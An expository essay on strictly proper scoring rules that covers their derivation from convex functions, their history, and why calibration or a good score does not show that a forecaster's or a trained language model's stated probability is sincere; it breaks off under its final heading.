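# Strictly proper scoring rules and their assumption of an expected-score-maximizing reporter

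## What a scoring rule is and what it assumes about the reporter

A scoring rule is a function that assigns a number to a stated probability once the outcome is known. Weather services use scoring rules to grade forecasters, experimental economists use them to pay people for stating their beliefs, and machine learning engineers use them to train models. Most of the theory concerns strictly proper rules, under which someone can maximize her expected score only by stating the probability she actually assigns to the event. This guarantee is a theorem about reporters who want the highest expected score, so how far it applies to a person, or to a trained AI system that prints "70%" at the end of an answer, depends on how closely the person or system resembles such a reporter.

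Take a forecaster who has to announce a probability of rain for tomorrow. Her credence, meaning the probability she actually assigns to rain, is p = 0.7. Her report r is the probability she announces, which may be a different number. The outcome y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. A scoring rule S(r, y) turns the report and the outcome into a score, and higher scores are better. She does not know y when she speaks, so she compares reports by their expected score, which averages the two possible scores with her own credence as the weight:

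p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0)

Paying her r if it rains and 1 − r if it does not rewards confidence in the right direction, but it also rewards exaggeration. Her expected payment is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r, which keeps rising until r reaches 1. She earns 0.58 on average if she honestly reports 0.7, and 0.70 if she reports 1. Every forecaster with a credence above one half will therefore report 1, and every forecaster below one half will report 0, so readers can't tell how sure any of them was. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the same fault in forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature, where a linear score leads the forecaster to put too much probability on the values she finds most likely.

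The Brier score repairs this by squaring the error: S(r, y) = −(y − r)². If she reports 0.7, she scores −0.09 when it rains and −0.49 when it stays dry, an expectation of −0.21. If she reports 0.9, the two scores are −0.01 and −0.81, and the expectation falls to −0.25. The extra confidence gains her 0.08 with probability 0.7 and costs her 0.32 with probability 0.3, which is a bad trade. A little algebra shows that it is a bad trade at every credence, because the expected Brier score equals

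−p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The first term does not depend on the report r. The second term is zero when r = p and negative otherwise, and its absolute value is the expected score the reporter loses by reporting r when her credence is p. For the Brier score this loss is (r − p)², so reporting 0.9 with a credence of 0.7 loses her 0.04 in expectation.

### Three strictly proper rules

Three rules come up again and again in the literature. For two outcomes they are:

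- Brier: S(r, 1) = −(1 − r)² and S(r, 0) = −r²
- Logarithmic: S(r, 1) = ln r and S(r, 0) = ln(1 − r)
- Spherical: S(r, 1) = r / √(r² + (1 − r)²) and S(r, 0) = (1 − r) / √(r² + (1 − r)²)

The forecaster with credence 0.7 can expect the following from four possible reports.

| Rule | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Brier | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.30 |
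| Logarithmic | −0.69 | −0.61 | −0.76 | −∞ |
| Spherical | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The Brier and spherical rules are bounded, with scores from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1 respectively. The logarithmic rule has no lower bound. A forecaster who announces a 100% chance of rain scores minus infinity if it stays dry, so a reporter with any doubt should never announce a probability of 0 or 1.

A rule is proper if, whatever the credence p, no report has a higher expected score than r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Suppose a rule gives a score of 1 if the outcome is the one the forecaster called more likely than not, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 whether she reports 0.7, 0.51 or 0.99. This rule is proper because reporting her credence never lowers her expected score, but it is not strictly proper because other reports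 do equally well. The same is true of a rule that gives every report the same score. There are many strictly proper rules, and each one comes from a strictly convex function G. *Proper Scoring Rules and Bregman Divergences* (Ovcharov, 2015) traces this theorem through several versions back to the 1950s.

### Where the rules came from

The problem began with weathermen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained from the US Weather Bureau that grading schemes tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system". A forecaster often found it easier to work out which forecast would grade well than to work out the weather. Brier wanted a scheme that could not push the forecaster in any undesirable direction, and proposed the squared error. (The original version adds up the errors for rain and for no rain and treats low numbers as good, so it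 is the formula above doubled and with the sign turned round.)

The logarithmic rule followed two years later, in 1952. *Rational Decisions* (reprinted as Good, 1992) suggested it as a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and noted its connection with information theory.

The computer scientist John McCarthy took up the weatherman again in 1956. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the question was how to pay a weatherman so that he reveals his actual subjective probabilities. The 1956 paper also asked how to pay him so that he runs the experiments his client would want run, given what they cost him. The answer was to sell him the client's business and add a fair side bet on the weather. McCarthy characterized proper rules for any finite set of outcomes. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts that the statistician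 Leonard Savage then made such rules a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery credit the term "proper" to Winkler and Murphy, writing in 1968.

### What "report what you believe" takes for granted

The calculation that led to 0.7 and the proof for any other strictly proper rule rely on the same five assumptions about the forecaster.

1. She has one definite credence. The number 0.7 went into the expectation before she chose a report. A person who finds rain "fairly likely", and who would say 0.6 or 0.8 depending on how the question came up, has no single p for the report to match. She will still announce a number if someone pays her to, and the number will look just like an honest forecast.

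2. She values the score linearly. A gain of 0.08 has to be worth exactly a quarter of what a loss of 0.32 hurts. Economists call such a person risk-neutral: she values a gamble at its expected payoff and gives no extra weight to its spread. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, calls risk neutrality the implicit assumption behind proper scoring rules, and concludes that whoever uses one to learn a belief must first know everything that drives the reporter's attitude to uncertainty. A risk-averse forecaster under the Brier score, for instance, shades her report toward 0.5.

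3. She wants nothing besides the score. Boutilier, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, observed in 2012 that designers of scoring rules usually assume experts who "derive utility only from the quality of their predictions". An expert who also cares what a client does with the forecast will usually have a reason to bend it. A forecaster whose brother sells umbrellas is a mild case. Other motives can work in favor of honesty, too. McCarthy remarked in the letter to Shubik that society may run better than the theory predicts because people like to do what others expect of them, quite apart from the reward.

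4. She cannot influence the event. The formula holds p fixed while r varies. That is safe for rain and much less safe for a forecast that a bank will fail or that a project will finish by Friday. Under the Brier score an honest forecaster with credence 0.7 expects −0.21, while one who can make the event certain and then report 1 expects 0. So the same rule that makes her honest about a fixed event also pays her to fix the event.

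5. She finds the exact maximum. The top of the curve is flat. A report of 0.75 instead of 0.7 costs her 0.0025 in expected Brier score, which she would need a very long run of forecasts to notice. Brier did not expect forecasters to derive the best report and trusted "a little experience" with the score to teach them that overclaiming fails. Yet the Weather Bureau trial met early criticism, which Brier put down mostly to people not understanding the method, or to their dismay at how seldom they could forecast rain with any confidence.

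A reporter who meets the second, third and fifth conditions is an expected-score maximizer, meaning it picks the report with the highest expected score and cares about nothing else. The first condition ensures that the reporter has a p, and the fourth ensures that p stays fixed while it chooses.

Some of the conditions are easier for an outsider to check than others. An employer can usually tell whether a forecaster can influence the weather. But whether she has a definite credence, and whether she wants anything besides a good score, are facts about her mind, and her report is often the employer's only evidence of them. This makes it hard to test the assumptions using the reports. A report of 0.6 may come from a credence of 0.6, or from a credence of 0.7 and a dislike of risk.

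### Paying a forecaster and training a model

Everything so far treats the score as an incentive. In Wu's doctoral thesis on scoring rules, *Trustworthy AI* (2025), that use begins when someone posts the rule. The reporter then states a forecast, the outcome occurs, and the reporter receives the score. The reporter forms a belief first, and the rule affects what they choose to say about it.

Scores are also used to fit statistical models. The modeler picks the model, from a family of candidates, that has the highest average score over past cases. Gneiting and Raftery call this optimum score estimation and note that under the logarithmic rule it is maximum likelihood estimation. Strict propriety matters here even though no one's honesty is in question, because it ensures that a model giving the true probabilities, if the family contains one, will score highest given enough data. A rule that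 is not proper could favor a wrong model. For machine learning, Wu gives the corresponding conditions that the learning algorithm must reach the best expected score and be able to represent the best predictor.

The two uses share the same mathematics, so they are easy to confuse. In the incentive use, p is the reporter's credence. In the training use, p is how often the event happens in similar cases, and training moves an output toward that frequency. The fit can succeed without any prior belief. For example, a regression with two coefficients, fitted to ten years of barometer readings, will give good probabilities of rain under the logarithmic rule, though few people would say that it believes anything about rain.

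Wu deliberately models predictors and language models as rational agents that maximize a score, arguing that this description is minimal and assumes no particular view of their internal workings. This is a sensible way to work out which outputs a training procedure favors. But it cannot be evidence that a trained system has a credence and reports it, because that claim depends on internal facts that the description leaves out.

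A language model produces text by sampling, so each prompt has a probability distribution over possible outputs. Researchers call that distribution the model's policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy in repeated steps. The model samples outputs, a reward function gives each one a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more probable. One widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares the reward of each sampled answer with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

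Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score and the model prints "70%" on a question about rain. If it rained, the reward is −0.09, and the algorithm makes "70%" more or less likely on similar prompts depending on how that reward compares with those of the other sampled answers. The 0.7 in the text is different from the policy's probability of printing that text, which might be 0.95 or 0.05. A credence, if the model has one, would be a third probability. The reward depends only on the printed number and the weather, so the algorithm can compute it and update the policy without access to a credence. Training may still produce sincere reports if the model has something like a credence and consulting it is the easiest way to score well. But any other procedure that prints the same numbers earns the same reward.

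### Calibration and sincerity

The most common test of stated probabilities is calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she reports a 0.7 probability of rain, and likewise for her other reports. Brier checked this for a series of 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast probability was below 0.20, which is about right, but only half the time when it was between 0.80 and 1.00.

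Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes such a comparison in one number. The analyst groups similar reports into bins, takes the gap between the average report and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of reports. Suppose a forecaster reports a 0.9 chance of rain on 60 days, of which 48 are wet, and a 0.3 chance on 40 days, of which 12 are wet. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.06.

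That procedure does not use the forecaster's beliefs. Calibration relates reports to events, whereas sincerity relates a report to a credence, so a reporter can have either without the other. The forecasters in Brier's series may well have meant every 0.9 they wrote down, in which case they were sincere but overconfident. Brier gives ten forecasts for a period in which it rained three times. A forecaster who wrote 0.3 on all ten days would have been perfectly calibrated, but insincere if she had felt nearly sure about several of them. Unlike a check of calibration alone, the Brier score would have penalized her, with an average of −0.21, worse than the roughly −0.095 for the forecasts actually made.

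ECE can even favor an insincere report. Wu considers two days on which the true chances of rain are 25% and 75%. A forecaster who reports these chances puts one report in each of two bins. Each day is either wet or dry, so neither report can match the outcome in its bin, and her expected ECE is 0.375. If she says 0.5 both times, both reports share a bin and her expected ECE drops to 0.1875. Over a long run of such days, both figures shrink toward zero, so a forecaster who reports the true chances and one who always says 0.5 get nearly the same ECE. According to Wu, no earlier measure of calibration error was fully truthful, and the thesis proposes modified versions that are.

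A strictly proper score avoids that fault, but a good score does not show that a forecast is sincere either. For the 85 forecasts, Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. A clerk in her office could do this for her by changing every 0.9 to 0.5 before publication, because it rained on half of those days. The published forecasts for those days would be perfectly calibrated and would score −0.25 on average instead of −0.41, but she would still think the chance of rain was 0.9. Training on a strictly proper score can have the same effect inside a model, by changing how the model turns whatever it has computed about the weather into a printed number.

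## Proof: every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex function

Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster with credence p expects a score of −p(1 − p). For example, she expects −0.21 when her credence is 0.7, −0.25 when it is 0.5, and −0.09 when it is 0.9. This expected score is a strictly convex function of p. Every strictly proper rule has a strictly convex function of this kind, usually called G, and the rule can be rebuilt from G.

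G is strictly convex, which means that a straight line joining any two points on its graph runs above the graph between them. For two outcomes, the theorem is that a rule with finite scores is strictly proper if and only if there is a strictly convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1 such that

S(r, y) = G(r) + G′(r)(y − r)

for every report r and both outcomes y. Here G′(r) is the slope of G at r. If G has a kink at r, G′(r) can be the slope of any line that touches the graph there and never rises above it. Written out for the two outcomes, the formula is

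- if it rains: S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)
- if it stays dry: S(r, 0) = G(r) − r·G′(r)

Suppose we draw G above the interval from 0 to 1, along with its tangent at the report r. The tangent's height above 1 is the score if it rains, and its height above 0 is the score if it stays dry. Because the tangent is straight, its height above p is the average of these two scores with weights p and 1 − p, which is the expected score of a forecaster with credence p. To maximize her expected score, she therefore picks the report whose tangent is highest above p. Because G is strictly convex, the tangent at p meets the curve there and every other tangent passes below it, so her best report is p and no other.

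### From the curve to the rule

Start with any strictly convex G and define the scores by the formula.

1. A forecaster with credence p who reports r expects p[G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)] + (1 − p)[G(r) − r·G′(r)]. Multiplying out and collecting terms leaves G(r) + G′(r)(p − r).
2. If she reports r = p, the second term vanishes and she expects G(p).
3. If she reports anything else, she expects the height above p of the tangent at r, and this is less than G(p). Suppose the tangent touched the curve at p as well as at r. The straight line joining those two points of the curve would then lie along the tangent. Strict convexity puts the curve below that line between the two points, so the curve would run below its own tangent, which a convex curve never does.

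### From the rule to the curve

Now start with a strictly proper rule S.

1. For each report r, draw the straight line L_r that has height S(r, 0) above 0 and height S(r, 1) above 1. Its height above p, L_r(p), is the expected score of report r for a forecaster with credence p.
2. Define G(p) as L_p(p), the expected score of an honest report. Strict propriety means that L_r(p) < G(p) whenever r differs from p.
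3. Take two different credences a and b and a point between them, m = (1 − λ)a + λb. Because L_m is straight, G(m) = L_m(m) = (1 − λ)L_m(a) + λL_m(b). By step 2, L_m(a) is less than G(a) and L_m(b) is less than G(b). Hence G(m) < (1 − λ)G(a) + λG(b), which is strict convexity.
4. The line L_r meets G at r and lies below it everywhere else, so it is a tangent, and its slope S(r, 1) − S(r, 0) serves as G′(r). Reading off its heights above 1 and above 0 gives the formula.

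In *Convexity and incentive design*, Border calls the proof "surprisingly easy". McCarthy stated the result without proof in 1956, but Hendrickson and Buehler did not publish a full proof until 1971.

Step 4 also shows that the slope of G is the forecaster's stake in the outcome, meaning how much higher her score will be if it rains than if it stays dry. With a report of 0.7 under the Brier score, the stake is −0.09 − (−0.49) = 0.40.

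The linear rule, which gives a score of r if it rains and 1 − r if it does not, shows why the lines must be tangent to the curve even when the curve is strictly convex. An honest forecaster's expected score is p² + (1 − p)², which is strictly convex. At 0.7 this curve has a slope of 0.8, but the stake at that report is only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The line for that report cuts through the curve instead of touching it, and the lines for more extreme reports pass above the curve at 0.7. Keeping the curve and replacing the lines with its tangents makes the rule strictly proper. The scores become 1 − 2(1 − r)² for rain and 1 − 2r² for no rain, which is the Brier score doubled and raised by 1.

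Doubling a rule, adding 1 to it, or adding a bonus that depends only on the weather does not change the reporter's incentives. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) call two rules equivalent if they differ only in these ways. In the picture, such a bonus adds a straight line to G, which tilts the curve and all its tangents together.

If a rule is proper but not strictly proper, its G is linear over some interval. For example, the rule that gives 1 if the outcome reported as more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise, has G(p) = max(p, 1 − p). Its graph is a V with its point at p = 1/2. Reports of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same tangent line, so they earn the same scores.

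The convexity of G also makes evidence worth having. Suppose the forecaster, now at 0.7, can look at a radar image that will move her credence to 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability. If she reports now, she expects a Brier score of −0.21. If she looks first, she will expect either −0.25 or −0.09, which averages −0.17. McCarthy's paper was titled "Measures of the value of information", and he later recalled that Shannon, the founder of information theory, put it in the Proceedings of the National Academy.

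### More than two outcomes, and scores of minus infinity

If tomorrow may bring rain, snow or neither, the report becomes a list of probabilities r = (r₁, r₂, r₃) that add up to 1. All such lists form a triangle whose corners stand for certainty in one outcome. G becomes a bowl-shaped surface over the triangle, and planes take the place of tangent lines. The height of the plane at each corner is the score for that outcome. For any finite number of outcomes, the score when outcome i happens is

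S(r, i) = G(r) + G′ᵢ(r) − Σⱼ rⱼG′ⱼ(r)

The list G′(r) is a subgradient of G at r, a list of slopes for which the plane through G(r) stays on or below the surface: G(q) ≥ G(r) + Σⱼ G′ⱼ(r)(qⱼ − rⱼ) for every other list q. Where the surface is smooth, the ordinary gradient is a subgradient. At a crease there are several subgradients, and the designer of the rule may pick any of them. The two-outcome proof also works here because the expected score of a fixed report is still a linear function of the credences. Gneiting and Raftery extend the theorem to forecasts of continuous quantities.

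In a slightly different version, the score is the gradient itself, with no correction term. The economist Jacob Marschak pointed out in 1959 that the logarithmic rule doesn't fit this version if G is Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, because the derivative of G with respect to pᵢ is ln pᵢ + 1 rather than ln pᵢ. Hendrickson and Buehler answered by dividing each pⱼ inside the logarithm by the sum of all of them. This leaves G unchanged when the probabilities sum to 1, but makes the derivative exactly ln pᵢ. In the formula above, the correction term cancels the extra 1.

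The logarithmic rule causes a more serious difficulty at the edges, where its scores can be minus infinity. Savage's 1971 version of the theorem allowed only finite scores and deliberately excluded this rule. To include it, Gneiting and Raftery require rules to be regular, meaning that every score is finite, except that it may be minus infinity for an outcome to which the report gave probability zero. An honest forecaster's expected score is still finite under this exception. If she is certain that it will stay dry and reports a 0 probability of rain, the minus infinity has weight zero in her expectation and contributes nothing, by the convention that zero times infinity is zero.

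Scores of plus infinity are still forbidden. Waggoner (2021) explains in *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* that if a report could earn plus infinity under some outcome, it would be optimal for anyone who gave that outcome any positive probability, so the rule would not elicit their beliefs.

In the picture, a score of minus infinity corresponds to a vertical tangent. The logarithmic rule's G is finite at both ends of the interval, but it falls so steeply from 0 that no line of finite slope can touch it there and stay below it. McCarthy had written that "any convex function of a set of probabilities may serve", adding only that the derivative had to be taken in a suitable generalized sense. Waggoner defines that sense for finitely many outcomes by allowing tangents with infinite slopes, and proves that every convex G on the full set of probability lists then yields a proper rule. A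 strictly convex G yields a strictly proper rule, whichever subgradients the designer picks.

Rules that are otherwise finite also have some freedom at the edges. *Existence and Uniqueness of Proper Scoring Rules* (Ovcharov, 2018) shows that at a boundary point there are either no finite subgradients or infinitely many. The logarithmic rule has none, while the Brier score has infinitely many, because at p = 0 any line through the curve's endpoint that slopes down more steeply than the curve also stays beneath it. A designer could change the score for reporting exactly 0 and then seeing rain from −1 to −100, and the rule would still be strictly proper.

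### Three rules from three curves

The common rules now follow from their curves by differentiation.

For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p) = p² − p, with slope 2p − 1. If it rains, the score is r² − r + (1 − r)(2r − 1) = −(1 − r)². If it stays dry, the score is r² − r − r(2r − 1) = −r².

For the logarithmic rule, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), with slope ln p − ln(1 − p). If it rains, the score is r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r) + (1 − r)[ln r − ln(1 − r)]. The two terms in ln(1 − r) cancel and ln r is left. The same cancellation for a dry day leaves ln(1 − r). This G is the negative of Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, and many statisticians call G an entropy function for any rule. (Those who treat low scores as good, as Waghmare and Ziegel do, work with −G, which is concave.)

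For the spherical rule, G(p) = √(p² + (1 − p)²), with slope (2p − 1)/G(p). If it rains, the score is G(r) + (1 − r)(2r − 1)/G(r). Putting both terms over G(r) gives the numerator r² + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)(2r − 1), which simplifies to r, so the score is r/√(r² + (1 − r)²). For a dry day it is (1 − r)/√(r² + (1 − r)²). The squares of these two scores add up to 1, so the pair, plotted as a point in the plane, lies on a circle of radius 1. With more outcomes it lies on a sphere, which gives the rule its name.

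### The cost of misreporting

A forecaster who reports r with credence p gives up the difference between what honesty would earn her and what she expects from r:

D(p, r) = G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r)

This is the vertical gap between the curve and the tangent she chose, measured at her credence. Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence, after a 1967 paper by Lev Bregman on optimization. It is zero when r = p and positive otherwise.

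- For the Brier score, substituting p² − p for G gives D(p, r) = (r − p)².
- For the logarithmic rule, it gives D(p, r) = p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − r)]. This is the relative entropy of p with respect to r, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence.
- For the spherical rule, it gives D(p, r) = √(p² + (1 − p)²) − [pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)]/√(r² + (1 − r)²). If θ is the angle between the arrows from the origin to the points (p, 1 − p) and (r, 1 − r), the cost is the length of the first arrow times 1 − cos θ.

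Take the forecaster with credence 0.7 who reports 0.9. The table follows her tangent under each rule.

| | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the curve at 0.9 | −0.090 | −0.325 | 0.906 |
| Slope there | 0.800 | 2.197 | 0.883 |
| Score if it rains | −0.010 | −0.105 | 0.994 |
| Score if it stays dry | −0.810 | −2.303 | 0.110 |
| Expected score with credence 0.7 | −0.250 | −0.765 | 0.729 |
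| Expected score of an honest 0.7 | −0.210 | −0.611 | 0.762 |
| Cost of misreporting | 0.040 | 0.154 | 0.033 |

The losses in expected score in the last row are in different units, since doubling a rule doesn't change what it elicits. But we can compare how each rule treats different errors. If her credence is 0.9 and she reports 0.7, instead of the reverse, the Brier loss is still 0.040, the logarithmic loss falls from 0.154 to 0.116, and the spherical loss rises from 0.033 to 0.039. So between these two values, the logarithmic rule penalizes overclaiming more than underclaiming, and the spherical rule does the opposite.

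Only the Brier score treats p and r symmetrically. Gneiting and Raftery cite Savage's result that, with two outcomes, if the expected loss from misreporting is symmetric in p and r, it must be a multiple of (r − p)².

Some measures of distance between probabilities, such as the plain gap |p − r|, can't be misreporting costs. For each fixed report r, the cost is G(p) minus a straight line, so it can have a sharp corner at p = r only if G has a corner at r. The gap |p − r| has such a corner for every r, so G would need a corner at every point, and no convex function has corners everywhere. Waghmare and Ziegel note that relative entropy is the only member of the φ-divergences, a large family of distances that statisticians use, that comes from a proper scoring rule. This also rules out the Hellinger and total variation distances, which belong to the same family.

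### A rule as a bundle of bets

The curve can also be broken down into simple bets. Suppose the forecaster can buy three tickets, each of which pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. They cost 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and her report r is an instruction to buy every ticket priced below r. If her credence in rain is 0.7, each ticket is worth 0.7 to her, so an honest report buys the first two, with expected gains of 0.45 and 0.20. If she reports 0.8, she also buys the third, on which she expects to lose 0.05. If she reports 0.6, she buys the same two tickets as she would by reporting 0.7 and expects the same gain, so the rule these tickets define is proper but not strictly proper.

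With a ticket at every price between 0 and 1, that slack disappears. Some prices may carry more tickets than others, and the density of tickets at price c is G″(c), the second derivative of G. To see this, differentiate the two scores with respect to the report:

- if it rains, S(r, 1) changes at the rate (1 − r)G″(r)
- if it stays dry, S(r, 0) changes at the rate −r·G″(r)

These are the profit and the loss on G″(r) tickets bought at price r. A forecaster with credence p who raises her report r expects to gain at the rate (p − r)G″(r). This rate is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above it, so she stops at r = p. This is a second proof that the rule is strictly proper for any G with a positive second derivative.

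Adding up the nudges recovers the scores:

S(r, 1) = S(1, 1) − ∫ (1 − c)G″(c) dc, for c from r to 1

S(r, 0) = S(0, 0) − ∫ c·G″(c) dc, for c from 0 to r

On a rainy day, her score falls short of the best possible score by the profits she would have made on the tickets she declined, and on a dry day by the prices of the tickets she bought. Statisticians call the formula with G and its tangents the Savage representation, and this version with thresholds the Schervish representation, after a 1989 paper by Mark Schervish. The threshold version needs slightly stronger assumptions about continuity, which exclude rules such as the Brier score with a special penalty of −100 at a report of exactly 0. It also covers curves with kinks, where a block of tickets has the same price. For example, the rule that rewards naming the likelier outcome has all its tickets priced at 0.5. A rule is strictly proper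 when every interval of prices, however short, contains some tickets.

The three familiar rules differ in where they put their tickets.

| Rule | Weight G″(c) | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 | c = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Logarithmic | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 4 | 11.1 | 101 |
| Spherical | (c² + (1 − c)²)^(−3/2) | 2.83 | 1.35 | 1.03 |

The Brier score spreads the tickets evenly across prices, the logarithmic rule piles them up near 0 and 1, and the spherical rule concentrates them around one half. Her expected loss from misreporting is the total she expects to lose on the tickets she handles wrongly. If she reports 0.9 with a credence of 0.7, she buys every ticket priced between 0.7 and 0.9, overpaying by c − 0.7 on a ticket priced at c. Under the Brier score, the total is the integral of 2(c − 0.7) from 0.7 to 0.9, which is 0.04, as before. Under the logarithmic rule, the overpriced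 tickets become more numerous as the price approaches 1, so exaggerating near certainty leads to a large expected loss.

The weights also determine which of two wrong forecasts scores better. Suppose it rains on 70% of a long series of days, and one forecaster always reports 0.5 while another always reports 0.88. Their average Brier scores fall short of the best possible by 0.040 and 0.032, so the forecaster who reports 0.88 does better. Under the logarithmic rule the shortfalls are 0.082 and 0.115, and the one who reports 0.5 does better. All strictly proper rules rank a constant forecast of 0.7 first, but they can rank the other forecasts differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that no amount of data will remove this difference. Similarly, when a score is used to fit a model that can't match the true frequencies, the choice of rule affects which of the available wrong models scores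 best.

The tickets correspond to decisions that others might base on the forecast. For example, a farmer can cover her hay at a cost of c, or leave it uncovered and lose 1 if it rains. She should cover it if the chance of rain is above c. Other farmers have other costs, and a rule's weight at c is how much farmers with cost c count in the score. The philosopher Levinstein uses this interpretation of Schervish's theorem to put a practical value on a credence. Averaging the losses from the decisions that a credence might guide gives exactly the kind of inaccuracy measure that philosophers of belief had favored on other grounds. Researchers also use threshold decisions to test whether a language model acts on the probabilities it reports.

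A designer can therefore choose a weight and derive a scoring rule from it. Someone who pays for flood forecasts may care mostly about small probabilities, and can choose the weight 1/c, which is large when c is near 0 and close to 1 when c is near 1. Integrating twice gives G(p) = p ln p − p, and the formula gives a score of ln r − r if the flood comes and −r if it does not. With credence p the expected score is p ln r − r, whose derivative p/r − 1 is zero only at r = p. Gneiting and Raftery describe a family of rules that Buja, Stuetzle and Shen built from such weights in 2005. It includes the Brier and logarithmic rules, as well as a score that underlies boosting, a machine learning method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one.

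### What is special about the logarithmic rule

The best-known reason to prefer one strictly proper rule over the others favors the logarithmic rule. Suppose two forecasters both give rain a probability of 0.5, and it rains. The first puts the remaining 0.5 on snow, while the second divides it equally between snow and dry weather. Under the logarithmic rule, each scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. Under Brier's original score, which adds up the squared errors for all three outcomes, the first forecaster gets −0.50 and the second gets −0.375. Their spherical scores are 0.71 and 0.82.

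A rule is local if the score depends only on the probability the report gave to the outcome that occurred. With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only strictly proper local rule, apart from multiplying it by a positive constant or adding constants. Border leaves the proof as an exercise, and it is short if the score is h(rᵢ) for a smooth function h that is the same for every outcome.

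1. Suppose an honest forecaster moves a tiny amount of probability ε from outcome j to outcome i. Her expected score changes by about ε[pᵢh′(pᵢ) − pⱼh′(pⱼ)]. The bracket must be zero, or else a small shift in one direction or the other would pay. So pᵢh′(pᵢ) = pⱼh′(pⱼ).
2. With three outcomes, any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1 can be the credences of two of them, because the third outcome takes up the rest. Given any a and b between 0 and 1, choose a number s small enough that a + s and b + s are both below 1. Then a·h′(a) = s·h′(s) = b·h′(b).
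3. So x·h′(x) is the same constant k for every x, and h(x) = k ln x plus a constant. Strict propriety requires k to be positive.

With only two outcomes, step 2 fails. The two credences must sum to 1, so the condition is just a·h′(a) = (1 − a)·h′(1 − a), which many functions satisfy. For the Brier score, h(x) = −(1 − x)², and both sides equal 2a(1 − a). Locality can't favor one rule over another here because the credence in one outcome determines the credence in the other.

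Whether locality is a virtue is a matter of opinion. The statistician José Bernardo, who proved a version of the result for continuous quantities in 1979, held that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they gave to a small interval around the true value. Atmospheric scientists have argued the opposite. If the temperature turns out to be 21 degrees, they want a forecast that favored 20 to score better than one that favored 35, even if both gave 21 the same probability. Gneiting and Raftery side with neither and call Bernardo's principle "subject to debate".

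### What the proof takes as given

Both halves of the proof assume a reporter who has a credence p and maximizes her expected score, as Border and Waggoner state explicitly. The theorem's "if and only if" therefore separates strictly proper scoring rules from other rules, but it doesn't establish which reporters behave like the one in the proof. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question under the Brier score doesn't contradict the theorem. It implies that her habit worsens her expected score by (p − 0.5)² per question, but not that she cares about the difference.

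An outsider can't calculate how much expected score a reporter loses by misreporting, because the loss depends on the reporter's credence p. Anyone who wants to infer the credence of a particular person or AI system from a report therefore needs separate evidence that the reporter maximizes expected score.

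## Derivation: how attitudes to risk change the report

Suppose a client pays a forecaster 1 − (r − y)² dollars, which is the Brier score plus 1. Her credence in rain is 0.8. If she reports 0.8, she gets $0.96 if it rains and $0.36 if it stays dry. If she reports 0.74, she gets $0.93 if it rains and $0.45 if it stays dry. The lower report reduces her expected payment by less than half a cent and narrows the gap between the two payments by 12 cents, so she may well prefer it if she dislikes risk.

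Economists describe her attitude with a utility function u, which gives the value she places on each payment. If u is concave, each extra cent is worth less to her than the one before, and she is risk-averse. If u is convex, she is risk-seeking. Either way, she now picks the report that maximizes

p · u(S(r, 1)) + (1 − p) · u(S(r, 0))

### The first-order condition

As r rises, the two scores change at the rates found earlier, (1 − r)G″(r) for rain and −r·G″(r) for dry weather. At her best report, the effects on her expected utility cancel:

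p · u′(S(r, 1)) · (1 − r)G″(r) = (1 − p) · u′(S(r, 0)) · r·G″(r)

Dividing by G″(r) and rearranging gives

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × u′(S(r, 1))/u′(S(r, 0))

The odds she reports equal the odds she believes, multiplied by what an extra cent is worth to her on a wet day relative to a dry day. If u is linear, an extra cent is worth the same to her on both days, so she reports p.

Now let u be the square root. Its slope at x is 1/(2√x), so the ratio is √(S(r, 0)/S(r, 1)). With a credence of 0.8, the odds she believes are 4 to 1, and her best report solves

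r/(1 − r) = 4 × √[(1 − r²)/(1 − (1 − r)²)]

The solution is r = 0.737. At that report the payments are 0.931 and 0.457. The square root of 0.457/0.931 is 0.70, and 4 × 0.70 = 2.80, which matches 0.737/0.263. Her expected utility is 0.907, compared with 0.904 for an honest report.

### Which way the report moves

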